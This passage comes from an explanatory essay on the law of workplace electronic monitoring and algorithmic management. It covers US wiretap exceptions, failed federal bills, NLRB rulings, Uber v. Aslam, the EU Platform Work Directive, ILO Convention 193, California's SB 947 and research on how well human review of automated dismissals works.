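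The first option offered little to most of the people concerned, since unions represented fewer than one office worker in five. The agency's study gave reasons for acting as well as for waiting, though the UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights* criticises the agency for recommending that Congress wait and see. The Labor Center has better support for saying that decades of later research have found that monitoring does increase stress. Don Edwards, a California congressman and longtime defender of privacy, did not want to wait. "It's an epidemic of monitoring," he said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Growing concern about privacy on the job*.

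### Why the law allowed it

Congress had passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, less than a year before the study came out. The Act updated a 1968 law against wiretapping and extended it to e-mail. It makes interception a crime and allows victims to sue, but two exceptions let employers listen to most calls.

Under the business-use exception, telephone equipment that a company uses in the ordinary course of its business does not count as an intercepting device. A supervisor can therefore listen to sales calls on an extension. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled on the same exception in the 1968 law. Carmie Watkins sold advertising by telephone for a company that told its staff it monitored sales calls. A supervisor heard her tell a friend about a job interview at another firm. The court held that a supervisor who came across a personal call could listen only long enough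 to find out that it was personal.

Under the consent exception, anyone may intercept a conversation if one party has agreed beforehand. Employers can get that agreement by having new staff sign a form, and someone who needs the job can hardly refuse. The wording matters, because the court held that Watkins had agreed to monitoring of her sales calls but not of her personal ones. Another part of the Act allows the provider of an e-mail service to read stored messages, and the employer is usually the provider for company accounts.

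The Act's ban on interception protects only the content of messages. Keystroke totals and call times are not content, so employers could collect them without relying on either exception. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that computers could combine enough of this data to show a person's pattern of behaviour. Germany's Federal Labour Court had used similar reasoning in the Rank Xerox case in 1984, but it could apply an existing law on codetermination, and American workers without a union had no equivalent.

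### The Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act

Between 1990 and 1993, Congress considered several versions of a bill to fill this gap. Senator Paul Simon of Illinois and Representative Pat Williams of Montana, both Democrats, sponsored the last version. Its main proposed rules were as follows.

- Notice: employers would tell workers in writing how they monitored them, what data they collected and how they used it.
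- Seniority: employers could monitor new staff at random for their first 60 working days. Limits applied after that, and random monitoring had to stop once someone had worked there for five years.
- Private places: employers could not monitor people in toilets, locker rooms or changing rooms.
- Records: workers could see the data on them, and employers could not judge or discipline anyone on output counts alone.
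- Enforcement: violations could cost up to $10,000, and workers could sue.

An employer with good reason to suspect serious misconduct could still monitor the suspect without notice. A 1991 version had gone further and required a light, tone or other signal during random monitoring.

The Communications Workers of America, 9 to 5 and the American Civil Liberties Union supported the bill. Manufacturers, banks, telemarketers and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed it, arguing that it would stop them from checking quality and catching fraud. The opponents were right about the signal, because a worker who hears a tone knows to be polite on that call. Their objection is much weaker against written notice, which tells workers that someone may be listening but not when. The five-year limit was the hardest part to defend, since experienced staff can also give customers wrong information for which the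 company may be liable.

Committees held hearings, but neither house voted on the bill. Democrats controlled Congress throughout these years, so party control cannot explain the failure. Republicans won both houses in November 1994, which ended any realistic chance of reviving the bill. Employers also had an easier task than in 1947 or 2001, when they needed Congress to pass legislation. Existing law already suited them, so they only had to prevent a vote.

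Congress did restrict another kind of workplace surveillance in 1988, when it barred most private employers from using lie detectors on staff and job applicants. Employers at the time gave about 98 per cent of the two million tests carried out each year, yet the Office of Technology Assessment reported that nobody had shown the tests to be valid for screening staff. Computer monitoring was harder to attack, because it did count the work and large companies relied on it. A much milder bill in 2000, which would only have required employers to notify workers of monitoring, also failed.

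### What happened in West Virginia

The official record supports only part of the common account that West Virginia limited telephone monitoring and then dropped the limit under pressure from companies. The West Virginia Legislature's *§61-3-24c*, part of the state code, traces the rule to a 1981 bill. The Legislature's *House Bill 1521* (1986) changed the restrictions. Under it, an employer may listen to calls between staff and customers if it tells staff and gives them unmonitored telephones for personal use. An employer that breaks the rule faces a fine of $50 to $200, and the offender can be jailed for up to a year.

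The rule is still in force. According to the bill's heading, the governor's office asked for the change. That is consistent with business lobbying but isn't evidence of it. The rule is stricter in one respect than the notice laws that other states passed later, because it guarantees workers an unmonitored telephone. West Virginia also bans electronic surveillance in rest rooms, locker rooms and employee lounges, with fines of $500 to $2,000, according to FindLaw's *West Virginia Code § 21-3-20*.

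### Notice laws

Three other states require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring.

| State | In force since | What the notice must cover | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 1998 | Almost any electronic monitoring on the employer's premises | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 |
| Delaware | 2001 | Telephone, e-mail and internet use | $100 per violation |
| New York | 2022 | Telephone, e-mail and internet use | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 |

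If computer monitoring came into wide use in the mid-1980s, the first of these laws came about 13 years later, and after some 40 years there is still no general federal rule. The laws give workers no right to refuse monitoring, and a company can comply with a paragraph in its handbook. Mignucci adds in *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures*, a 2025 article in a Columbia law journal, that Connecticut workers cannot sue under their law. The law also does not cover data collected off the employer's premises, so a Connecticut court let the city of Bridgeport discipline an employee with location data it had collected without notice.

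Rogers (2020), in *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change*, argues that employment law not only fails to restrain such systems but also encourages employers to choose technology that gives them more power over staff, because it lets them gather workplace data and install new technology without workers' agreement. The notice laws barely limit that freedom.

### Hidden cameras and the duty to bargain

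Unionized workers have more protection. In 1997 the Labor Board ruled that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras, one of which a worker had found in a rest room. The Board compared cameras to drug tests, which can also lead to people losing their jobs, and decided that installing them was not the kind of business decision that Justice Stewart had wanted to exempt from bargaining. A federal appeals court agreed in a 2003 case against National Steel, stressing that the company had to negotiate but did not have to accept any particular terms.

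Workers can win a ruling that their employer should have bargained over cameras and still not have their discipline reversed. Anheuser-Busch installed hidden cameras at a brewery without bargaining and caught workers using drugs. In 2005 an appeals court confirmed that the company should have bargained, but the Board later let the discipline stand because the Act forbids it to reinstate anyone dismissed for cause. German courts may likewise accept evidence from an unapproved camera.

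Unions can win firmer limits in a contract. UPS drivers obtained a ban in 2023 on discipline "based solely on technology".

Workers without a union can complain only if monitoring interferes with their right to organise. The Board has long held that an employer breaks the law by doing something out of the ordinary to watch union activity. In 2019 it ruled against a manager who had asked an employee to spy on organisers' private Facebook group. But software that tracks everyone all day is routine, so the more thoroughly a company monitors its staff, the harder it is to show that the company has done anything out of the ordinary.

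Jennifer Abruzzo, then the Board's general counsel, tried to change this in an October 2022 memo. She proposed that the Board presume a violation if an employer's monitoring and management, taken as a whole, would tend to stop a reasonable employee from exercising the right to organise. The employer could answer that its practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate need. If that need outweighed the workers' rights, the employer could continue the practices but would normally have to disclose the technology, why it was used and how the data were used.

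The general counsel decides which cases to prosecute but does not make the Board's law, so the memo did not bind employers. Her acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew it in February 2025, and the Board does not appear to have adopted the test since. The present general counsel, Crystal Carey, is unlikely to revive it. As a lawyer for Amazon in 2018, Carey told the Board's staff that the company's system generated productivity warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, though managers could override them.

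### A bargaining order without a union

Mignucci thinks even Abruzzo's test would be too weak, because a company like Amazon could easily claim a business need. She proposes that the Board treat algorithmic management as unlawful whenever an employer imposes it without bargaining, and order the employer to negotiate over it with its workers, whether or not they have a union.

The negotiations would be open to all workers and would cover what data the company collects, how it uses them, when the data can lead to discipline and how workers can appeal. The Board could supply a mediator or put workers in touch with a union for advice. The negotiations would produce a memorandum on this one subject, not a full union contract.

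The legal basis for the proposal is *Gissel*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that lets the Board order bargaining if an employer's serious violations have made a fair union election impossible. Most of the workers in *Gissel* had signed union cards, but Mignucci relies on a passage suggesting that the Board might act without proof of a majority in exceptional cases. One appeals court accepted this in 1980, but the appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected it in 1983, and the Board has followed the second ruling. Any employer can challenge a Board order in the Washington court, so the proposal would probably fail there unless the Supreme Court stepped in. Mignucci's alternative, an order to bargain only for workers who choose to join a group, would not impose a representative on anyone, but it too would reverse the Board's settled practice.

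The proposal also assumes that monitoring prevents organising. Mignucci cites an analysis of five studies in which algorithmic management made people less inclined to help others, and notes that workers had unionised only one Amazon warehouse. But Amazon also fights unions in more traditional ways, and automated scheduling helped start the union campaign at Starbucks. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1987 that monitoring had prompted organising at some firms that had no union. These cases make it hard to treat all such software as an inherent barrier to organising.

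Suppose the order survived in court and reached a warehouse of 1,000 people with no union. Turnover in Amazon's warehouses has run as high as 150 per cent a year. At that rate, the warehouse would replace the equivalent of its whole staff every eight months. If the dispute took as long as the one over the Otis time studies, which lasted more than three years, most of the workers who complained would have left before the talks began. Those who remained could demand information about the system, which is more than a notice law gives them.

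They would have little power to change it, because the employer could still impose its own terms after a deadlock. Under Mignucci's proposal, a company could answer every question honestly, reject every demand and leave its software unchanged. In Germany, a neutral chair can break the deadlock. Mignucci accepts that even 100 workers ready to strike could not put enough pressure on an employer of 1,000, and sees the order as a way to start organising the rest.

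## Platform work: from court cases to an EU directive and a global treaty

Most of the rules on paid time, quotas and bargaining protect only employees. Ride and delivery companies such as Uber, Deliveroo and Glovo direct work through an app but treat most of their workers as self-employed, so the courts first had to decide whether these workers had an employer. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the European Commission thinks about one in five platform workers are wrongly classified. They also repeat the usual figure of 43 million platform workers in the European Union, which began as a forecast for 2025. The older estimate was about 28 million.

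### How an app directs a driver

When a passenger asks for a ride, the software offers the trip to a nearby driver, who has a few seconds to accept it. The company sets the fare and raises it where passengers outnumber cars, which draws drivers there without anyone ordering them to go. Afterwards the passenger rates the driver from one to five stars, doing the work of an inspector without pay. If a driver's rating falls too low, or the software flags possible fraud, the company can close the driver's account, which the industry calls deactivation.

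Uber's early rating rules in London were strict. The company intervened when a driver with at least 200 trips averaged less than 4.4 stars, and removed drivers who did not improve. A driver whom nobody rated below four could therefore be at risk of losing the work. If 122 of a driver's 200 passengers gave four stars and the other 78 gave five, the average would be 4.39.

In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said a company had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli). Drivers in other countries said they took rides that felt unsafe because refusing might hurt their ratings. Low pay adds to the pressure. A survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux found that they earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage.

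### Uber v. Aslam

Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar drove for Uber in London. They and other drivers claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday, and an employment tribunal agreed with them in 2016. British law has a category between employees and the self-employed, called "workers", who get both rights but no protection against unfair dismissal. Uber argued that it was only a booking agent and that each driver ran a small business with the passengers as customers, and its written terms supported that.

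Uber lost every appeal, and on 19 February 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that its drivers were workers. Lord Leggatt relied on five facts. He wrote that judges should start from the purpose of the statute instead of the written contract, since otherwise the company that drafted the contract could decide whom the statute protected.

1. Uber set the fares, and drivers could not charge more.
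2. Uber wrote the contract, and drivers had no say in it.
3. Uber tracked how often drivers refused or cancelled trips, and logged them off for a time if they did so too often.
4. Uber decided which cars were acceptable and used passengers' ratings to warn and remove drivers.
5. Uber kept contact between driver and passenger to a minimum, so drivers could not build up customers of their own.

A driver could therefore earn more only by working longer hours while meeting Uber's standards. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about the beef boners in *Rutherford*, who owned their knives but did not have a business they could take elsewhere.

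The Court also held that the drivers were working whenever they were logged in, in their licensed area, and willing to accept trips. A month later Uber promised the minimum wage and holiday pay to more than 70,000 British drivers, but it counted time only from when a driver accepted a trip. Suppose a driver meets the Court's conditions for 40 hours a week, spends 24 of them on trips or on the way to passengers, and clears £280 after costs. The driver earns £11.67 an hour by Uber's count but £7 by the Court's, which is below that spring's British minimum wage of £8.91.

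| | From accepting a trip | From logging in |
|---|---|---|
| Hours counted | 24 | 40 |
| Pay per hour | £11.67 | £7.00 |
| Weekly shortfall against the minimum | None | £76.40 |

This repeats the pottery workers' dispute over unpaid minutes, but with 16 hours a week at stake instead of a few minutes a day. The ruling left room for a different answer when drivers wait for offers from several apps at once, as many now do.

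### Spain's rider law

Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2020 that a courier for Glovo, a Spanish delivery app, was an employee. The government then negotiated a law with the main union and employers' federations, and it took effect in August 2021. The delivery companies opposed it, and some riders demonstrated to stay self-employed. If delivery apps were in wide use in Europe by about 2015, the law came about six years later. Organised protest began in August 2016, when Deliveroo couriers went on strike in London.

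The law presumes that delivery couriers are employees if the company organises, directs or controls their work, including through an algorithm. A separate rule lets works councils at any company, whether or not it runs an app, ask for the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects working conditions or people's access to jobs.

Deliveroo left Spain within months. Glovo changed its terms to give couriers more choice over hours and kept most of them self-employed until 2025. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. When a large company contests a presumption of employment, enforcing it still depends on inspectors and courts.

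### The EU directive and a closed account

The European Commission proposed an EU-wide law in December 2021. Its draft listed five signs of control, and any two would have triggered a presumption of employment. Governments disagreed about the list for more than two years, and Germany and France did not back the final compromise in March 2024. The finished text has no list and leaves the test to each country (Witzak, 2026, *A window of opportunity at risk*). *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (European Union, 2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gave governments until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law.

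Suppose a courier in Vilnius, Lithuania, rides 45 hours a week for a food app. The app sets the fee for each delivery and tracks his phone. One Friday he opens the app and reads that the company has closed his account for fraud. The software flagged him because his recorded position jumped two kilometres within seconds on 12 deliveries that month. The jumps happened when his old phone lost its signal.

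To use the presumption of employment in Article 5, he must first show facts that indicate direction and control under national law, such as the fixed fees and penalties for refusing orders. The company must then prove that the relationship is something else (Alvarado, 2026, *EU Platform Work Directive*). This helps him because the company holds most of the evidence. But a national court with a narrow idea of control might never shift the burden of proof to the company. For contracts that began before 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the time since then, so he can't use it to claim back pay for 2025.

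The rules on algorithms in Articles 7 to 11 protect him even if he is genuinely self-employed. Article 7 bars the company's automated systems from processing data on his emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting any data while he is neither working nor offering to work. They also may not predict whether he will join a strike or infer his health, ethnic origin or union membership. The fraud score could lawfully use location records from his deliveries, but it would have been illegal to use his movements on his day off.

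Under Article 9, the company should have given him a written explanation of its systems by his first working day. The explanation has to cover what the company monitors, the main factors in automated decisions and how much each counts, and the grounds for closing an account. He can also ask for it at any time.

Article 10 lets software flag his account for closure, but a person must make the decision. The staff who oversee the system need training and the authority to overrule it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the company must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives taking part.

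Human review offers little protection if the reviewer approves everything. A reviewer with 300 flagged accounts to clear in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. In 2023, when Uber drivers used data protection law to challenge their dismissals, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

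Article 11 entitles the courier to written reasons by the day the closure takes effect, and to a named contact with whom he can discuss the facts. He asks for a review, which the company must answer within two weeks, and points out that customers confirmed all 12 deliveries. On the tenth day the company reopens his account. If he normally clears €60 a day and works six days a week, he has lost about €500, which he has to claim as compensation. If the company had rejected his explanation, he would have needed to go to court, because nobody outside the company takes part in the review.

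### Four countries on time

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to implement the directive, according to a Hungarian news report based on EUobserver's survey (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. Unions have warned that some governments plan to use the change to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

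The delay matters to workers because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until a national law implements it. If the Vilnius courier did the same job in Berlin, he would have to rely on German employment law and the EU's data protection rules. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for missing the deadline on a whistleblower protection directive.

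Subcontracting could weaken the presumption even where a country adopts it. A platform can hire a delivery firm that employs the couriers, while the platform's app still sets their prices and scores their work. The couriers are then employees of a company that controls little and may have little money. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support requiring German platforms to employ their couriers directly, as the upper house of the German parliament has suggested. Germany imposed such a rule on large slaughterhouses in 2021. Article 3 of the directive requires governments to protect people who work through intermediaries, but lets each government choose how.

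### The global treaty

The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against and the UK abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Employers' representatives and a few governments had argued during the talks for looser rules. A planned recommendation with more detailed guidance was not ready in time.

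The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), known as Convention 193, covers online tasks such as data labelling as well as driving and delivery. Under Article 9, governments must ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they actually work and get paid. The Convention does not presume that platform workers are employees. Workers who are employees must get at least any minimum wage that applies, not counting tips, and governments must consider whether to extend this to workers who are not.

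Its rules on software are similar to the EU's but looser. Before hiring workers, platforms must tell them about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. If such a system makes the decision to close an account, the worker can ask for a written explanation and a review, with "appropriate human involvement". The Vilnius courier would therefore get a human check only if he asked for one after the closure. Article 17 bans deactivation on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, which adds little where national law does not limit deactivation.

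The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the ILO registers the second ratification. It cannot bind any country before June 2027. On 1 December 2026, Simet and Bacciarelli were still urging governments to ratify it.

### The American contractor rule

The United States took a different course in November, when the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued a final rule changing how it decides who is an employee under the federal wage law. From 22 January 2027, control over the work and the worker's chance of profit or loss through initiative or investment are the two "core" factors and matter most. Skill, the permanence of the relationship and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production are secondary. The integrated-unit factor comes from *Rutherford*, where it helped the beef boners win.

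The rule replaces one from 2024 that the Department had stopped enforcing in May 2025. The 2024 rule listed supervision by technological means among the facts that could point to control. The draft of the new rule, published in February 2026, left this out. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), the draft also provided that certain requirements typical of contracts between businesses, including quality standards, do not count as control. *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the final rule treats agreed delivery deadlines and safety requirements in much the same way. An app company could try to describe a minimum star rating as a quality standard. In response to comments, the Department added an example about digital platform workers to the final text.

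Alex MacDonald, a lawyer in private practice, defended the change in Bloomberg Government's *The Department of Labor Is Right to Dump Algorithmic Management* (2026). He argues that monitoring and incentives show that a business lacks control, because it uses them when it cannot tell a contractor what to do. For example, a builder who pays a subcontractor extra for finishing early does not become the subcontractor's employer.

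He is right about the builder, but the general claim fits the history badly. Taylor used monitoring and incentive pay on employees whose every movement he wanted to prescribe. The subcontractor can negotiate the price and find other customers. Uber's London drivers could do neither on its app, and they faced penalties for refusing trips.

The new rule tells the Department's investigators how to apply the law, but it does not settle the matter in court, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. State law may also protect more workers. The rule gives actual practice more weight than the contract, as Lord Leggatt did, which could help a driver whose contract allows them to refuse trips but who loses offers for doing so.

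### The argument from flexibility

Platforms say their workers value the freedom to choose when to work, and that employment would take it away. *FLSA2019-6* (2019), a Labor Department letter about an app company, described people who designed their own schedules, rarely worked full-time through the app and often kept a competitor's app open to find the better offer. The lawyers Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026) say in *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App Based Contractor Work* that the Department's emphasis on initiative makes such choices more relevant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the final rule for similar reasons, and said it would help many sole proprietors outside the gig economy.

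Drivers appear to want the freedom to choose their hours. In 2019 the economist Keith Chen and colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's flexible hours as they would from a less flexible arrangement. The law does not prevent employers from letting employees choose their hours. In 1947 the US Supreme Court classed coal unloaders as employees even though they came to work when they pleased.

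The objection is stronger as a prediction about costs. A company that pays for waiting time has a reason to limit how many people wait. In 2019, New York City set minimum pay for app drivers with a formula that accounts for their time without passengers. Uber and Lyft later locked drivers out of their apps during quiet hours. Higher pay can therefore reduce flexibility even though the legal status does not require it. Full-time drivers may accept that exchange more readily than students who drive on Saturday nights.

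In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others spent about $200 million backing a California ballot measure that kept app drivers as contractors. It passed with about 59 per cent of the vote, and the state's highest court upheld it in 2024. The measure guarantees drivers 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and completing it, which is also how Uber chose to count working time in Britain.

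### Machines or firms

In *Digital Labor Platforms as Machines of Production* (2024), the law professor Veena Dubal and the economist Vitor Araújo Filgueiras argue that a platform is a machine a company uses to manage labour, as Ford used the conveyor belt, and not a kind of company. They criticise the EU directive for giving new rights only to people who work for firms that fit its definition of a platform. Other employers can use the same software to hire, time and dismiss people without taking on the directive's duties, and a firm could escape those duties by changing its business model.

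They compare these systems with early factory machinery and use injury data from the United States and Brazil to argue that platform work is alarmingly dangerous. They blame the way firms design and operate the software, and do not see the danger as inherent in it. Pay per delivery, ratings and the threat of deactivation all give couriers reasons to hurry, so the software could plausibly contribute to injuries. But couriers also face traffic and bad weather, so a study of the software's effect would have to compare them with couriers who ride the same streets for a human dispatcher.

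Article 12 of the directive requires platforms to assess the safety risks from their systems and bars them from using those systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers, but it protects only workers with employment status. Dubal and Filgueiras think such duties rely on companies to regulate themselves and will be hard to enforce. They want laws that apply to every firm that manages people with this kind of software, whatever it calls its workers. These laws would ban automated speed-ups, automated dismissals, and software-set pay that differs from one worker to the next.

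Their criticism is much stronger against Articles 7 to 11 than against Article 5. False self-employment is a particular problem at platform companies, while a warehouse picker is usually an employee already and gains nothing from a presumption of employment. The picker would gain from written reasons for a dismissal that software proposed, or from a ban on predicting who will join a union. Spain's 2021 law reflects this difference, since only its presumption is limited to delivery apps.

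## AI in ordinary workplaces: California and the European Union in 2026

The EU's platform rules protect people who work through an app, but software also directs people in ordinary jobs. In 2018, Crystal Carey described one such system, used by Amazon, in a letter to the Labor Board about a worker the company had dismissed from its Baltimore warehouse. The system tracked how fast each person worked, and she wrote that it "automatically generates any warnings or terminations".

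Lecher (2019) published the letter in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate*. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system and that it retrained workers who fell behind. It said it changed target rates only when more than 75 per cent of a warehouse's workers were meeting them. About 300 people left the Baltimore site over productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay on California's new law, the site had about 2,500 full-time staff, so the departures equalled roughly 12 per cent of the workforce in little over a year.

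A spokesperson also said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people. The letter and the denial can both be true if the software prepares each dismissal and a supervisor can cancel it. But because the dismissal goes ahead unless a supervisor cancels it, this protects workers only if supervisors review the cases. California will reverse that default from July 2027, when an employer that relies mainly on software to dismiss someone must first have a person confirm the decision.

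### How California's law works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The act defines an automated decision system as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produces a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). The output must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. The definition excludes calculators, databases and spam filters. It would almost certainly cover software that ranks warehouse workers by speed and flags the slowest, but probably not a plain table of their scans.

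When an employer wants to use such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee, it must follow these rules.

1. It may not rely solely on the system.
2. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses.
3. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
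4. When it announces the decision, it must tell the employee in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on a system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact.
5. On request, it must give the employee a meaningful description of the personal data the system used.

Employers also may not use these systems to infer characteristics such as race or disability, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights.

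The corroboration rule has a gap, because a reviewer may check an output against the same data that produced it. Suppose software flags a picker in Fresno for 47 minutes of idle time and recommends dismissing her. Her scanner's battery had died, and she had spent the time looking for another. The reviewer opens the scanner log, finds the same 47 minutes and confirms the flag. That seems to satisfy the law. The log would reveal an arithmetic error, but not why the scanner was silent. The law allows the reviewer to ask the picker what happened but does not require it, even though her explanation would oblige the employer to discard the flag as misleading.

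Even if the flag fails, she may lose her job, because employment in California is generally at will. SB 947 regulates how employers use one kind of evidence but does not require a good reason for dismissal.

She cannot sue under the Act. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has to bring the case. An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 per violation, and a court can also award damages. Once officials show that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Without that provision, any company could simply claim that its software was one factor among several. If each of the 300 Baltimore departures had been a single violation, the penalties would have totaled $150,000, a small sum for a company of Amazon's size.

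### What the legislature gave up

State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 7, which the legislature passed in September 2025. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to harmless tools, and to a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input.

McNerney's second bill left out the ban and the advance notice to workers and job applicants. An early draft let workers sue, but legislators removed that provision too. *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, shows how much else changed before Newsom signed the bill.

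| | June 2026 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Reviewer's task | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may rest on the system's own data |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned for any employment decision | Banned only for punishing the use of legal rights |
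| Details of the system | Its output, its supplier and any impact assessment | None required |

The June draft would have required the reviewer in Fresno to look beyond the scanner log. It would also have covered app drivers, whom California's voters kept as contractors in 2020. Uber and Lyft were among the draft's opponents.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947. The federation's coalition cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 per cent of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers. A fifth of those, or about one manager in eight overall, said they let it decide without human input. A survey by a website for job seekers is weak evidence for a number that high, but letting AI decide without human input is the practice the bill most clearly prohibits.

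The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, which also included hospitals, school administrators and the state's cities and counties. Its coalition wrote that the June draft regulated "even low-risk applications", that any misstep would lead to "costly litigation for even the smallest of employers", and that the draft would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias. The signed law largely addresses the litigation objection, since only public officials can bring a case. The objection about small employers still stands because SB 947 has no minimum size, while the state's warehouse quota law starts at 100 workers in one warehouse.

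After Newsom signed the package of AI laws, Danielle Ochs, an employers' lawyer at Ogletree, told the Guardian that "having 10 hoops you have to jump through per tool" did not reflect reality. SB 947 itself requires less than that for most tools, because its duties to corroborate and give notice apply only when software is the main basis for discipline or dismissal. A company that uses software to draw up shifts has little to do to comply.

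A collective agreement may also waive the law if the waiver is explicit and the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management. A strong union could use such a waiver to replace the statutory check with something better, such as a joint committee with access to the software's settings.

### Emotions and brain signals

Newsom also signed AB 1883, which Assembly member Isaac Bryan had proposed. From 1 January 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotional states or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of the brain or nervous system. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and tools used "to ensure safety" are exempt, according to SmarterArticles.

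Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) reports that nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care company, said automated systems rated how their voices sounded to patients. California's ban probably covers software that marks a nurse down for sounding impatient, but it does not cover software that times her calls. The EU has had a similar ban since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

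Legislators have found it easier to ban methods like emotion software than to restrict the counting of output. Lie detectors, which Congress restricted in 1988, also claimed to read a person's inner state. Few employers depend on emotion software, so the ban affects them little. Tech Times UK reports that a bill requiring employers to disclose when they use AI at work died in committee this year, though the unions plan to revive it.

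### Whether human review works

Human review can easily become a formality. SmarterArticles cites the term "quasi-automation", which the researcher Ben Wagner used in 2019 for systems in which people rubber-stamp automated decisions. Experiments suggest that even skilled reviewers often do this.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was deliberately wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent. If 30 of the 300 cases in Baltimore had been mistakes, reviewers who did as well as the most experienced radiologists would have caught about 14 and approved the other 16. Reading an X-ray is very different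 from judging a dismissal, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues ran an experiment closer to employment decisions, in which 528 people chose between job applicants with or without recommendations from simulated AI. People chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

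Workload makes the problem worse. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that people check automated systems less carefully when they are doing other tasks at the same time. Experts were affected too, and practice did not eliminate the effect. A manager who reviews flagged workers between other duties is in that position.

Human review works better when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were more accurate than the AI. A supervisor who knows that the scanners keep failing can correct software errors that a head-office reviewer who sees only the log would miss.

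Overruling software can make decisions worse. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's advice ended up with people who left sooner. This is a good argument against letting managers overrule a sound system on instinct. The argument is weaker for dismissals, where the worker can give the reviewer facts that the software never had.

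One simple remedy is for reviewers to reach their own judgement before they see the software's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that designs like this made people less likely to accept wrong advice, though people liked the designs less. SB 947 does not require this step, but a company could add it without new technology.

### The General Data Protection Regulation

Europe's rule on human decisions is older and not limited to employment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as dismissal clearly does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the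 contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

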